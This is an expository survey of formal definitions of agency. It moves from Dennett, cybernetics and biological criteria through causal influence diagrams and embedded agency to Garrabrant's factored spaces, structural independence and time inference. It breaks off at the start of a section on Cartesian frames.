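# Formal definitions of agency in causal and probabilistic frameworks

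## What a formal definition of agency has to capture

Loosely, an agent is something that chooses its actions for the sake of their consequences. Philosophers, biologists, economists and computer scientists all use the word, and most of them rely on the reader to recognise an agent intuitively. A formal definition replaces that intuition with a condition we can check. Given a mathematical model of some part of the world, such as a probability distribution or a graph of causes and effects, the condition determines whether the model contains an agent, and where.

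Results alone cannot determine whether something is an agent. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly blocks water as well as any valve, and a firm that sets its price to maximise profit is also very effective at producing a particular result. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the two by what would have happened under different circumstances. The firm would have charged a different price if customers had been more sensitive to price and it had known this, whereas the rock would have been the same if the pipe had been wider.

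Three more cases are good tests for any proposed definition. The first is a thermostat that turns a heater on when a room is cold and off when it is warm. Definitions differ on whether this is enough to make it an agent. The second, also from Kenton and colleagues, is a mouse that stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. The ground is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1, and the mouse gets a utility of 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The third is Mr Jones, a man who waters his lawn, from the third post in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI* by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues.

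Mr Jones has most of the properties that a definition of agency should capture. He has options, since he can turn the sprinkler on or leave it off. His choice influences the world, because the grass gets greener. He adapts, since he would probably not water the grass if it needed no water. This suggests he has a goal, green grass, which explains what he does. There is also some kind of boundary between him and the garden. MacDermott and colleagues count adaptation as the most important of these properties and treat them all as matters of degree (a thermostat has far fewer options than most people, because it can vary only the heater's output). They leave out a completely paralysed person, whom some uses of the word "agent" would include, because they are concerned with systems that act.

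### Older ideas of agency

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, one works out what the system is made of and applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as its maker intended, which is how nearly everyone predicts when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, one treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will further those desires in the light of those beliefs. In Dennett's view, having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system for which the intentional stance reliably predicts much of its behaviour.

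Dennett argues that the intentional stance can be applied even to a lectern, but that it adds no predictive power there. One could describe the lectern in his lecture room as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to remain there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone knew that already. For people, animals and computers, he argues, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict behaviour.

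That answer seems to tie agency to the limits of whoever is predicting. A sufficiently good physicist from Mars could predict every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares without mentioning a belief. Dennett replies that the Martian would miss something real, namely that indefinitely many other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Anyone can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works is an objective fact. He considers the thermostat a degenerate case. We can credit it with perhaps half a dozen beliefs, but hardly anything ties them to heat, because the same mechanism attached to other devices could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

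Two recent papers object to judging agency in this way. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) distinguishes predicting data from finding the causal mechanism behind them, and argues that only the mechanism explains them. Dennett could accept much of this, since he offers a criterion for which systems have beliefs but leaves open how they work inside. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that the approach is circular, because if outward behaviour is the only evidence of agency, it ends up defining agency, even though it can mislead about what happens inside a system. This objection is strongest against tests that use only a record of what a system did, because the rock and the firm differ in what they would have done in other circumstances.

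Cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, looked for purpose in a loop of cause and effect. Its founding essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), grew out of wartime work on a device for predicting the paths of enemy aircraft (Pickering, *The Birth of Cybernetics*). The essay calls behaviour purposeful when it can be interpreted as directed to a final condition. It ties purpose to negative feedback, in which a system uses signals from the goal to detect its remaining error and correct its movement. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful in itself. A clock is not, although someone made it for a purpose, because its movement has no final condition to reach. A gun is not purposeful in itself either, since its user may have a target or may fire at random. The thermostat easily meets this standard, but the rock does not.

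Decision theory offers the most exact of the older accounts of agency, but also the least informative. It defines an agent as something that selects the course of action that maximises expected utility, where utility is a number that ranks outcomes. Economics and much of artificial intelligence share this picture. But *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) recalls a classical result about inferring goals from behaviour, which is that a utility of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Requiring an agent to maximise *some* utility therefore excludes nothing. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees maximises a utility that ranks that outcome highest.

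A fourth approach starts from biology. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) argue that most definitions rely on words such as "perception", "action" and "goal", which need defining as much as "agent" does. They propose three conditions that they consider jointly necessary and sufficient for agency.

To be an individual, a system must distinguish itself from its surroundings. If an observer has to draw the boundary, the observer is an agent whose own identity needs explaining, perhaps by another observer, and so on without end. A living cell avoids this regress because it builds and repairs its own membrane.

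Interactional asymmetry requires that the system be a source of what passes between it and its environment. Accounts differ on whether the system must also supply the energy. Rosenblueth and colleagues class a bird's soaring flight as passive because the energy stays outside the bird throughout. Barandiaran and colleagues think a gliding bird is acting, because small wing movements steer it through forces it does not supply. They write the coupling of a system state S and an environment state E as two symmetrical equations, dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E), both of which depend on a set of background conditions. The symmetry breaks when the system's state changes some of those conditions for some stretch of time. For example, a diver drops in much the same way as a man who falls off a cliff, but the diver's muscles caused the drop.

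Normativity requires that the system regulate the interaction by a norm of its own, which it can fail to meet. Planets cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. A tremor caused by Parkinson's disease comes from the patient's body and still serves no norm, so it is no action. The verdicts of Barandiaran and colleagues on five cases show how the conditions come apart:

| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Serves a norm of its own? | Agent? |
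|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if it benefits the cell | no |
| Person with Parkinson's tremor | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bacterium swimming as its metabolism requires | yes | yes | yes | yes |

This standard is far stricter than requiring feedback. A thermostat would fail both individuality and normativity on this account, because its casing comes from a factory and its set point from its owner. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) similarly holds that in agents, norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria. Abel and colleagues split the last condition into having a goal and adapting behaviour to it, which brings the biological list close to the one Mr Jones illustrates.

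### Probability and causal graphs

Formalizing these ideas takes a few mathematical tools, and the mouse example can illustrate nearly all of them. The first is the set of possible worlds, meaning every way things could go, in as much detail as the model allows. For the mouse, a world specifies its choice D (left or right), its footing F (holds or slips) and the cheese's place C, which makes eight worlds. A random variable is a function that assigns a value to each world. One example is the mouse's final position X, which equals "right" in the worlds where the mouse chooses right and keeps its footing, and in those where it chooses left and slips. A probability distribution gives each world a weight, and the weights add up to one.

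Two variables are independent when learning one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. They are conditionally independent given a variable Z when this holds once Z is known, that is, when P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) · P(y | z). The mouse's choice and its utility U are dependent, since mice that choose to go right find cheese more often. They are independent given the mouse's final position, because a mouse that ends up on the right finds the cheese with probability 0.9 whichever way it chose to go.

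A directed acyclic graph displays such facts. Each variable is a node, arrows run to it from its direct influences (its parents), and no route along the arrows leads back to its start. The mouse's graph is D → X ← F together with X → U ← C. To read independences off a graph one uses d-separation, which Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define by asking whether known variables block a path between two nodes. The direction of the arrows does not matter for what counts as a path, only for what blocks it:

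- In a chain, such as D → X → U, knowing the middle variable blocks the path.
- In a fork, knowing the common cause blocks it. If the cheese gives off a smell, then smell ← C → U is a fork, and once the cheese's place is known the smell carries no further news about the utility.
- In a collider, such as D → X ← F, the path is blocked until someone learns the middle variable or something downstream of it. The mouse's choice is no guide to its footing. But an observer who knows that it chose right, and then finds it on the left, can conclude that it slipped.

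If a set of variables in a graph blocks every path between two other variables, X and Y, then X and Y are independent given that set in every distribution that fits the graph.

Independence is not enough to express causation. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* makes the standard objection that probability theory can express that mud and rain go together, but cannot express "mud does not cause rain". Hammond, Everitt and colleagues raise the same problem with rain and green grass in the second post of the same series as Mr Jones. Causal modelling addresses it with interventions, which require a structural causal model. Such a model has random, mutually independent background variables and modelled variables, each computed by a function of its parents and its own background variable. In the mouse example, X equals D if the footing holds and the opposite of D if the mouse slips;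 U equals 1 if X equals C and 0 otherwise.

An intervention on a variable X, written do(X = x), replaces its function with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. A soft intervention puts in a different function instead of a constant, as when someone rewires a thermostat so that it heats a warm room. Intervening differs from observing. Suppose the weather is cold half the time and a heater runs exactly when it is cold. Anyone who sees the heater running can be certain that the weather is cold, so P(cold | heater on) = 1. Forcing the heater on gives no information about the weather, so P(cold | do(heater on)) = 1/2.

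### Decisions

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with decision, utility and chance nodes. An arrow into a decision node is called an information link and shows what the agent knows when it decides. Unlike the other nodes, a decision node has no function of its own. The policy supplies this function, which is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action given the available information. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) writes the policy as a conditional distribution π(d | pa), where pa are the values of the decision's parents. It evaluates a policy by its expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of the sum of the utility variables.

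The mouse's diagram has no information links, so its only policies are to go left, go right or mix the two. Going right succeeds if the mouse keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Going left gives 0.30 and a coin toss gives 0.50, so the optimal policy is to go right. If we add a link from C to D, the mouse sees the cheese and can always head towards it, succeeding with probability 0.75. Everitt and colleagues call an observation material if removing it lowers the best attainable utility, as it does here from 0.75 to 0.70.

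The graph alone sometimes shows that an observation cannot be material. In one example, a university's model predicts students' grades from their gender and high school. The school affects the student's education, which affects the grade, while gender affects neither. Given the school and the prediction, gender is d-separated from the prediction's accuracy, so an optimal policy can ignore it.

With several agents, the diagram becomes a game graph, in which each agent has its own decisions and utilities. Each agent's best policy then depends on what the others do, so theorists look for an equilibrium, such as a set of policies in which no agent gains by changing only its own.

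The usual model for a sequence of decisions is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state is independent of anything earlier, given the current state and action. For a thermostat, the state could be the temperature of the room, the actions could be "heat" and "wait", and the reward could be higher the closer the room is to 20 degrees. A policy maps states to actions, and the best policy maximises the expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

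### Agents inside the world they act on

All of these models start with someone marking one node as the decision and another as the utility. Demski and Garrabrant argue in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that this convenience hides a deep problem, which they illustrate with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold every game he might be playing in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy, by contrast, is part of the real world in which she acts.

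The theory of rational choice describes Alexei. Its purest form is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It assigns probabilities to all computable environments and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so it cannot be part of any environment it considers. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic. An embedded agent like Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels. She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot hold a complete model of it. She can reason about herself and change herself. She is also made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, and some of her parts may come to work against her.

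It is unclear what it means for Emmy to choose an action. Alexei's world is a function from actions to results, so he can compare the results of different actions. Emmy will take only one action, and which one she takes is just another fact about the world. If she knows herself well enough to give the alternatives probability zero, calculating her expected utility conditional on one of them requires dividing by zero.

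The five-and-ten problem shows that logic does not avoid this difficulty. An agent that cares only about money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It knows its own program, which searches for proofs about what each action yields, takes the five if it can prove that the five yields more, and otherwise takes the ten. Consider the sentence "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". If the agent proved this sentence, it would take the five. Both parts of the sentence would then be true, the second because logic counts any "if" statement with a false condition as true. A proof of the sentence would therefore make it true, and the agent can prove this fact about the sentence. Löb's theorem states that whenever one can prove "a proof of P would make P true", one can also prove P. Given enough time, the agent therefore proves the sentence and takes the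 five.

Making the agent slightly uncertain about its own action does not solve this problem. An agent that almost always takes the left-hand path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, will judge the right-hand path by how badly things go when its circuits are damaged. Demski and Garrabrant see more promise in making the agent try each action with some small probability, so that over many similar games it can learn what its alternatives lead to.

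Causal influence diagrams avoid the puzzle because their decision node has no function until someone supplies a policy. Every action therefore stays open, and an intervention can set any of them from outside. In Emmy's case, whatever produces her action is already there, and it is as physical as the lawn and the sprinkler. Biehl (2018) makes the general point in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* that the same physical laws hold in a region of space that contains a human being as in one that does not. A definition that applies to Emmy has to identify her among variables that nobody has yet sorted into decisions, utilities and chance.

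## Independence and time from partitions and factored spaces

A modeller has to choose variables before sorting them into decisions, utilities and chance. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, points out that Judea Pearl's standard methods for inferring causes from data take this choice for granted. They start from a list of variables and a probability distribution over their values, and their conclusions depend heavily on which variables are on the list.

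Garrabrant starts with only a set of possible worlds and a distribution over them, so every variable that can be defined on those worlds is a candidate. Many of these variables are functions of one another, and causal graphs handle such variables badly. Garrabrant therefore proposes a different structure, which the 2021 paper calls a "finite factored set". *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) calls it a factored space and restates it in the usual language of random variables.

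### Variables as partitions

A partition divides a set of worlds into parts that do not overlap and together cover every world. A variable gives a partition by grouping the worlds in which it has the same value. The mouse's choice divides its eight worlds into four in which it goes left and four in which it goes right. Its final position also divides them into two groups of four, but the groups are different. Independence depends only on a variable's partition, not on how its values are labelled, so a temperature can be in Celsius or Fahrenheit because both give the same partition.

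One partition is at least as fine as another if it separates every pair of worlds that the other separates. Y is a function of X exactly when X's partition is at least as fine as Y's, because anyone who knows X can work out Y. Two variables taken together also form a variable, whose partition separates two worlds exactly when at least one of the original partitions does. The eight worlds in the mouse example have 4,140 partitions, so even this small example has thousands of variables, nearly all unnamed.

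### Worlds as combinations of factors

A factored space is a set of worlds in which each world is a combination of separate settings. The mouse's worlds can be described this way, by the mouse's choice, the footing and the cheese's place. A set of partitions is a factorisation if each partition has at least two parts and picking one part from each always leaves exactly one world. These partitions are called the factors.

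The number of worlds therefore equals the product of the number of parts in each factor, here 2 × 2 × 2. This means a set with a prime number of worlds has only a trivial factorisation, with a single factor that puts each world in its own part. A set of four worlds has four factorisations, and a set of eight has 1,681.

A distribution fits a factored space if the factors are independent under it, so that each world's probability is the product of the probabilities of its settings. The factors have the same role as the background variables of a structural causal model, and every other variable is a function of them.

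Because of this requirement, a distribution can rule out some factorisations. We could also factor the mouse's worlds into final position, footing and cheese, and compute the choice from position and footing. Suppose the mouse chooses right with probability 0.8. It then ends up on the right with probability 0.8 if its footing holds and 0.2 if it slips, so position and footing are dependent and this factorisation does not fit. If the mouse chooses by tossing a fair coin, both probabilities are 0.5 and both factorisations fit.

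### History, independence and time

The history of a variable X, written H(X), is the smallest set of factors that determines X's value. With the obvious factorisation, the history of the mouse's choice is {choice}, the history of its final position is {choice, footing}, and the history of its utility is {choice, footing, cheese}.

There is always a unique smallest set of factors that fixes X. Suppose sets J and K each fix X. Every factor outside their overlap lies outside J or outside K, so we can change these factors in two steps, first those outside J and then the rest. Neither step alters X, so the overlap also fixes X. Repeatedly taking overlaps therefore leads to the smallest set.

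Garrabrant and colleagues define two further ideas from histories:

- X and Y are structurally independent if their histories have no factor in common. The 2021 paper calls this orthogonality.
- X is before Y in structural time if H(X) lies within H(Y), and strictly before Y if H(Y) also contains something more.

The cheese's place is structurally independent of the mouse's position. The position is strictly before the utility. The choice and the cheese's place have no order, since neither history contains the other. Here "before" means only that if the factors are revealed one by one, in any order, the position becomes known no later than the utility.

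Structural independence alone also determines structural time. X is before Y exactly when every variable that is structurally independent of Y is also structurally independent of X. If X's history contained a factor that Y's did not, that factor would be structurally independent of Y but not of X. Garrabrant regards this as a natural way to understand time, even outside the theory of factored spaces.

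### Histories after conditioning

Conditional histories need an extra requirement because learning something can link factors that were independent. For example, if the factors are two coins and we learn that they landed the same way up, the only worlds left are both heads and both tails. The set containing only the first coin still determines that coin's value, but now so does the set containing only the second. The intersection of these sets is empty and doesn't determine the value, so there is no unique smallest set that does.

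The remedy is to require that the event we condition on splits into a product. Let C be the event, meaning a set of worlds. A set J of factors generates X given C if two things hold:

1. Within C, the factors in J fix X.
2. C contains every combination of a setting of J that occurs in C with a setting of the remaining factors that occurs in C. In symbols, C = C_J × C_rest.

The conditional history H(X | C) is the smallest set of factors that generates X given C. In the coin example, the first coin alone fails the product condition, because C contains an outcome where the first coin is heads and one where the second is tails, but not "heads, tails". Only the empty set and the set of both coins satisfy the condition, and the empty set doesn't determine the first coin's value. The history of the first coin, given that the coins match, is therefore both coins. X and Y are structurally independent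 given a variable Z if, for every value z of Z, their histories given Z = z have no factor in common.

In the mouse example, this gives the same answers as d-separation. Given that the mouse ends up on the right, the choice has the history {choice, footing}, because choice and footing now determine each other. The utility has the history {cheese}, because it now depends only on where the cheese is. These histories don't overlap, so the choice and the utility are structurally independent given the position. Choice and footing share a history, so they are dependent given the position, as expected when conditioning on a collider.

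### From a causal graph to a factored space

Any causal graph over variables with finitely many values can be turned into a factored space. The recipe of Garrabrant and colleagues creates one factor for each node and each combination of values its parents can take. Consider the graph X → Y with two-valued variables, where X = 1 means that a room is cold and Y = 1 means that its heater runs. X has no parents and gets one factor, a. Y gets two factors, b₀ for what the heater does when the room is warm and b₁ for what it does when the room is cold. Three two-valued factors make eight worlds:

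| a (is it cold?) | b₀ (heater if warm) | b₁ (heater if cold) | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

X always equals a, so H(X) = {a}. Y equals b₀ when a is 0 and b₁ when a is 1. Changing b₀ or b₁ can therefore alter Y, and changing a alters Y whenever b₀ and b₁ differ. So H(Y) = {a, b₀, b₁}, and X is strictly before Y.

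Conditioning on X = 0 shrinks Y's history to {b₀}. Conditioning on Y = 0 expands X's history to all three factors, because no factor splits off from the other two in the four worlds that remain. For a to split off, for instance, there would have to be six worlds, since a still has two possible settings and the pair (b₀, b₁) has three.

Each world in the table specifies what the heater did and what it would have done in the other kind of weather. A working thermostat has b₀ = 0 and b₁ = 1, and a heater stuck on has b₀ = b₁ = 1. The construction assumes that b₀ and b₁ are independent, but a heater that sometimes sticks would make them agree more often than chance. No one could detect this error from records of X and Y alone, because each occasion reveals only one of the two responses.

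Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the translation matches each distribution that fits the graph with exactly one distribution that fits the factored space. They also prove that two sets of nodes are d-separated given a third set exactly when they are structurally independent given that set, and that one node is an ancestor of another exactly when the first is strictly before the second.

### Where causal graphs fail

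The advantage of factored spaces shows when some variables are functions of others. Let X be a list of numbers, let Y be their mean, and let Z be Y plus independent noise. Three facts hold:

- Given Y, X is independent of Z, because the individual numbers carry no further news about Z once the mean is known.
- Given X, Y is independent of Z, because X already determines Y and there is nothing left to learn about it.
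- Z depends on X and Y taken together.

These facts conflict with the intersection axiom, which d-separation always satisfies. Under this axiom, if Z is separated from X given Y, and from Y given X, then Z is separated from the pair (X, Y). So no causal graph has d-separations that match all the independences here. The natural graph X → Y → Z misses the independence of Y and Z given X, because conditioning on X does not block the direct arrow from Y to Z. A stronger criterion, D-separation with a capital D, allows for nodes that are functions of their parents, but it does not cover this case either.

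A factored space can easily represent this case. Suppose X consists of two bits, and take each bit and the noise as factors. Given Y, Z's history is the noise alone, while X's history is the two bits if the mean is one half and empty otherwise, so the two histories never overlap. Given X, Y is fixed, so its history is empty and overlaps with nothing. Without conditioning, Z's history shares both bits with the histories of X and Y, which makes Z dependent on both.

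Variables of this kind appear whenever someone describes the same thing at two levels of detail. The temperature of a gas is a function of the energies of its particles, and the position of an object in a photograph is a function of the pixels. Most earlier work gives each level its own causal model and links the models by a translation. A factored space can include variables from both levels. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that this may help with Dennett's intentional stance, since describing a system by its goals is much coarser than describing its parts.

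An agent chooses by predicting the effects of its choice, so the effects seem to come both before and after the choice. Garrabrant also hopes to resolve this apparent loop by treating the prediction and the effects as different variables, with the prediction modeled as a coarser version of the effects. A coarser variable's history always lies within the finer one's, so the prediction can come before the choice and the choice before the effects. This is a suggestion and not yet a worked-out model.

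### Three kinds of independence compared

Statistical independence is a property of one distribution, d-separation of a graph, and structural independence of a factored space. All three obey four basic rules but differ on two others. In the table, "X ⊥ Y given W" stands for any of these kinds of independence.

| Rule | Statistical | d-separation | Structural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry: X ⊥ Y given W implies Y ⊥ X given W | yes | yes | yes |
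| Decomposition: X ⊥ (Y, Z) given W implies X ⊥ Y given W | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak union: X ⊥ (Y, Z) given W implies X ⊥ Z given (Y, W) | yes | yes | yes |
| Contraction: X ⊥ Y given W and X ⊥ Z given (Y, W) imply X ⊥ (Y, Z) given W | yes | yes | yes |
| Intersection: X ⊥ Y given (Z, W) and X ⊥ Z given (Y, W) imply X ⊥ (Y, Z) given W | no | yes | no |
| Composition: X ⊥ Y given W and X ⊥ Z given W imply X ⊥ (Y, Z) given W | no | yes | yes |

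Statistical independence obeys the intersection rule when every combination of values has positive probability. But a variable that is a function of another makes some combinations impossible, so a theory that allows such variables must drop the rule. Structural independence violates the rule in the same way as statistical independence.

Structural independence satisfies composition, meaning that a variable independent of each of two others is also independent of the pair. Statistical independence can violate this. Suppose two fair coins are tossed independently, and their XOR is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. The first coin is independent of the second, and also of the XOR, since the coins match half the time however the first one lands. But the second coin and the XOR together determine the first coin, so it is not independent of the pair. A cipher that combines a message with random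 bits works on the same principle, because neither the random bits nor the encrypted text alone reveals anything about the message.

The first coin and the XOR are independent only because the second coin is fair. If the second coin instead lands heads with probability 0.51, the two coins match with probability 0.51 when the first lands heads and 0.49 when it lands tails, so the XOR depends on the first coin. (Garrabrant and colleagues bias the first coin instead, which leaves this independence intact.) The two coins remain independent of each other whatever their biases. Structural independence requires independence that holds whatever the coins' biases. The XOR and the first coin are therefore not structurally independent, even when they are statistically independent, because the XOR's history contains both coins and so overlaps with the first coin's history.

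### The soundness and completeness theorem

The main theorem of the subject is that X and Y are structurally independent given Z if and only if they are statistically independent given Z in every distribution that fits the factored space. Soundness means that structural independence guarantees statistical independence in all these distributions, and completeness is the converse. The corresponding theorem for d-separation follows as a special case.

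To prove soundness, let A and B be events whose histories given C have no factor in common, and let J be the history of A given C. By the product condition, C consists of a constraint on J, with probability c, and a constraint on the remaining factors, with probability d. Adding A tightens only the constraint on J, changing its probability from c to a. Adding B tightens only the other constraint, changing its probability from d to b. Then P(A and C) · P(B and C) = ad · cb, while P(A and B and C) · P(C) = ab · cd. The two products are equal, which is what independence given C requires.

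Completeness is harder. Garrabrant and colleagues call a factor relevant to A if changing the probabilities of that factor alone can change the probability of A. Leave conditioning aside for simplicity, and suppose that A and B are independent in every distribution that fits. Take two such distributions P and Q that differ in only one factor. Their average R also fits, because averaging changes only that factor. A and B are therefore independent under P, Q and R alike, and writing this out gives

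(P(A) + Q(A)) · (P(B) + Q(B)) = 2 · P(A) · P(B) + 2 · Q(A) · Q(B),

which rearranges to (P(A) − Q(A)) · (P(B) − Q(B)) = 0. Switching from P to Q thus changes the probability of A or that of B, but never both.

This covers one pair of distributions at a time. To extend it to all pairs, the proof uses the facts that these probabilities are polynomials and that a one-variable polynomial with infinitely many zeros is zero everywhere. It follows that no factor is relevant to both A and B. The last and longest step shows that the history of an event consists of exactly its relevant factors, so the histories of A and B do not overlap.

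Garrabrant's original proof uses polynomials throughout. Each event has a polynomial with one term for each world in the event, and each term is the product of that world's settings. With two coins, the polynomial for "the first coin lands heads" is h₁h₂ + h₁t₂, which factors into h₁(h₂ + t₂). The polynomial for "the coins match" is h₁h₂ + t₁t₂, which cannot be factored because the event fails the product condition.

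Under a stronger version of completeness, X and Y are structurally independent given Z if they are independent given Z in some distribution and in all fitting distributions close enough to it. An accidental independence therefore disappears under some arbitrarily small change in the probabilities, as it did when the second coin's bias moved by one percentage point.

### Inferring time from data

The theorem allows us to work backwards from independences in data to the order of variables. Suppose someone sends a bit over a noisy line. The bit is 1 with probability 0.8, and the line flips it with probability 0.1. An observer sees many pairs of bits but does not know which bit of each pair was the original. The four possible pairs have these probabilities:

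| Sent bit | Received bit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.18 |

A causal graph over the two bits alone cannot determine which way the arrow points, since either direction fits any distribution of two variables. Garrabrant adds a third variable, V, which records whether the bits match. V is independent of the sent bit, because the bits match with probability 0.9 whatever was sent, but it depends on the received bit. The probability of a match is 0.72/0.74 (about 0.97) if a 1 arrives and 0.18/0.26 (about 0.69) if a 0 arrives.

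Let X be the sent bit and Y the received bit. The argument needs only two pieces of data, that X and V are structurally independent and that V is not constant:

1. Y and V together determine X, so H(X) lies within the union of H(Y) and H(V).
2. H(X) has no factor in common with H(V), so all of H(X) lies within H(Y).
3. X and Y together determine V, so by the same reasoning H(V) also lies within H(Y).
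4. V is not constant, so H(V) contains at least one factor. That factor belongs to H(Y) but not to H(X).

H(X) is therefore strictly smaller than H(Y), and the sent bit is strictly before the received one. This holds in every factored space that could have produced the data, including spaces with factors that the observer never sees.

In a second example, Garrabrant shows that hidden factors can matter by adding a third bit. Given the second bit, the third is independent both of the first bit and of whether the first two bits match. Together with a few dependences, this establishes that the first bit is before the second and the second is before the third. Garrabrant shows that these data are consistent by giving a factored space with twelve worlds, although the observer can distinguish only eight. Its third factor has three settings, which set the third bit to 0, set it to 1, or copy it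 from the second bit.

All such inferences rely on the assumption that the independences in the data are structural. A world in which the received bit came first could produce the same table of probabilities, but only if its underlying probabilities happened to balance exactly. The assumption is reasonable, and the usual methods for causal graphs rely on a similar one, but it does not always hold.

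It is also debatable whether the resulting order is an order in time. Garrabrant gives the example of a symbol that is either 0 or 1 and, independently, either blue or green. Following the philosopher Nelson Goodman, one could also describe it as "bleen" (a blue 0 or a green 1) or "grue" (a green 0 or a blue 1). Colour and number precede bleen and grue in this order because they are the basic concepts from which bleen and grue are built, not because anything happened earlier.

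### Limits of the theory

Some distributions do not fit any factored space without accidental independences. The simplest example gives equal probability to four worlds. Four worlds can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split defines a binary variable. Any two of these variables are independent, but together they determine the third. Structural independence cannot reproduce this pattern because it obeys composition, which means that a variable independent of each of two others is also independent of the two jointly. The noisy line has the same problem if the sent bit is 1 exactly half the time. V is then independent of each bit, and the argument above would put each bit strictly before the other. Garrabrant considers this a major obstacle to inferring causes among mathematical statements from the probabilities a reasoner assigns to them, where nearly uniform distributions are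 likely to be common.

Data might reveal something about the factors even if no two variables are independent. A space with n two-valued factors has only n adjustable probabilities, whereas an arbitrary distribution over m worlds has m − 1. If m is larger than n + 1, the factors can produce only a lower-dimensional subset of all possible distributions. Data that fit such a subset could therefore be evidence about the factors, though Garrabrant does not develop a method for using it.

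The 2021 paper also leaves open whether inferring time is decidable, meaning whether an algorithm can always determine if a given order follows from a given set of independences and dependences. Checking every factored space up to a certain size would be enough if larger spaces never changed the answer, but Garrabrant has no proof of such a bound.

Finiteness is a further restriction. With infinitely many coins, the events "all heads" and "all tails" each depend on every coin, so they should not count as structurally independent. But in any distribution that keeps the coins independent, at least one of these events has probability zero and is therefore independent of everything, so completeness fails. The variable "finitely many heads or infinitely many" causes a different problem, because ignoring any finite number of coins leaves it unchanged. No single coin belongs to every set of coins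 that determines it, so the intersection of these sets is empty even though the variable is not constant.

*A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer, 2025) extends the theory to any number of factors, with any range of values. It fixes a reference distribution and considers only distributions with the same probability-zero events. If the reference distribution makes all the coins fair, then "all heads" has probability zero and is treated as an event that never happens, which removes the counterexample. Conditional histories may vary with the value of the conditioning variable, and the definition ignores differences of probability zero. Mayer replaces the product condition with the requirement that the chosen factors be independent of the rest given that variable, and shows that checking this in the reference distribution is enough. Soundness and completeness then hold again.

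The drawback is that a history now depends on the reference distribution as well as on the factors. Mayer constructs a variable Z on a space with two continuous factors, each of which falls into either a "low" or a "high" interval. Over most of the space, each value of Z leaves four possible points, which form the corners of a rectangle. In the finite theory a rectangle satisfies the product condition, so the two factors would be independent given Z. But here the regions that supply the fourth corner are slightly squeezed. With one choice of parameters and a uniform distribution, each factor is low with probability 0.508 given Z. If the factors were independent given Z, both would be low with probability 0.258, but the actual probability is 0.254. A distribution concentrated equally on the four corners of a single rectangle makes them independent given Z, so no single history is correct for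 both distributions.

Mayer also applies the criterion to structural causal models and uses it to recover the direction of causation in a toy case. These models previously had no equivalent of d-separation for arbitrary functions of their variables.

Even where the theory works perfectly, it supplies only independence and time order. In the factored space, the mouse's choice, its footing and the cheese's location are all the same kind of factor, and nothing marks one of them as the mouse's decision.

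## Choice, observation and counterfactuals in Cartesian frames and factored spaces

The idea of a choice has to come from elsewhere, and an earlier theory by Garrabrant starts with it. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) describes the world as the joint result of what an agent chooses and what everything else does. A Cartesian frame over a set of possible worlds consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that gives a world a · e for each pair of options a and e.

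Suppose someone looks at the weather and then goes out with or without an umbrella. It is either rainy or sunny, so there are four worlds, and the person has four options:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella** | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| **None** | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| **Umbrella if rain** | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| **Umbrella if sun** | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

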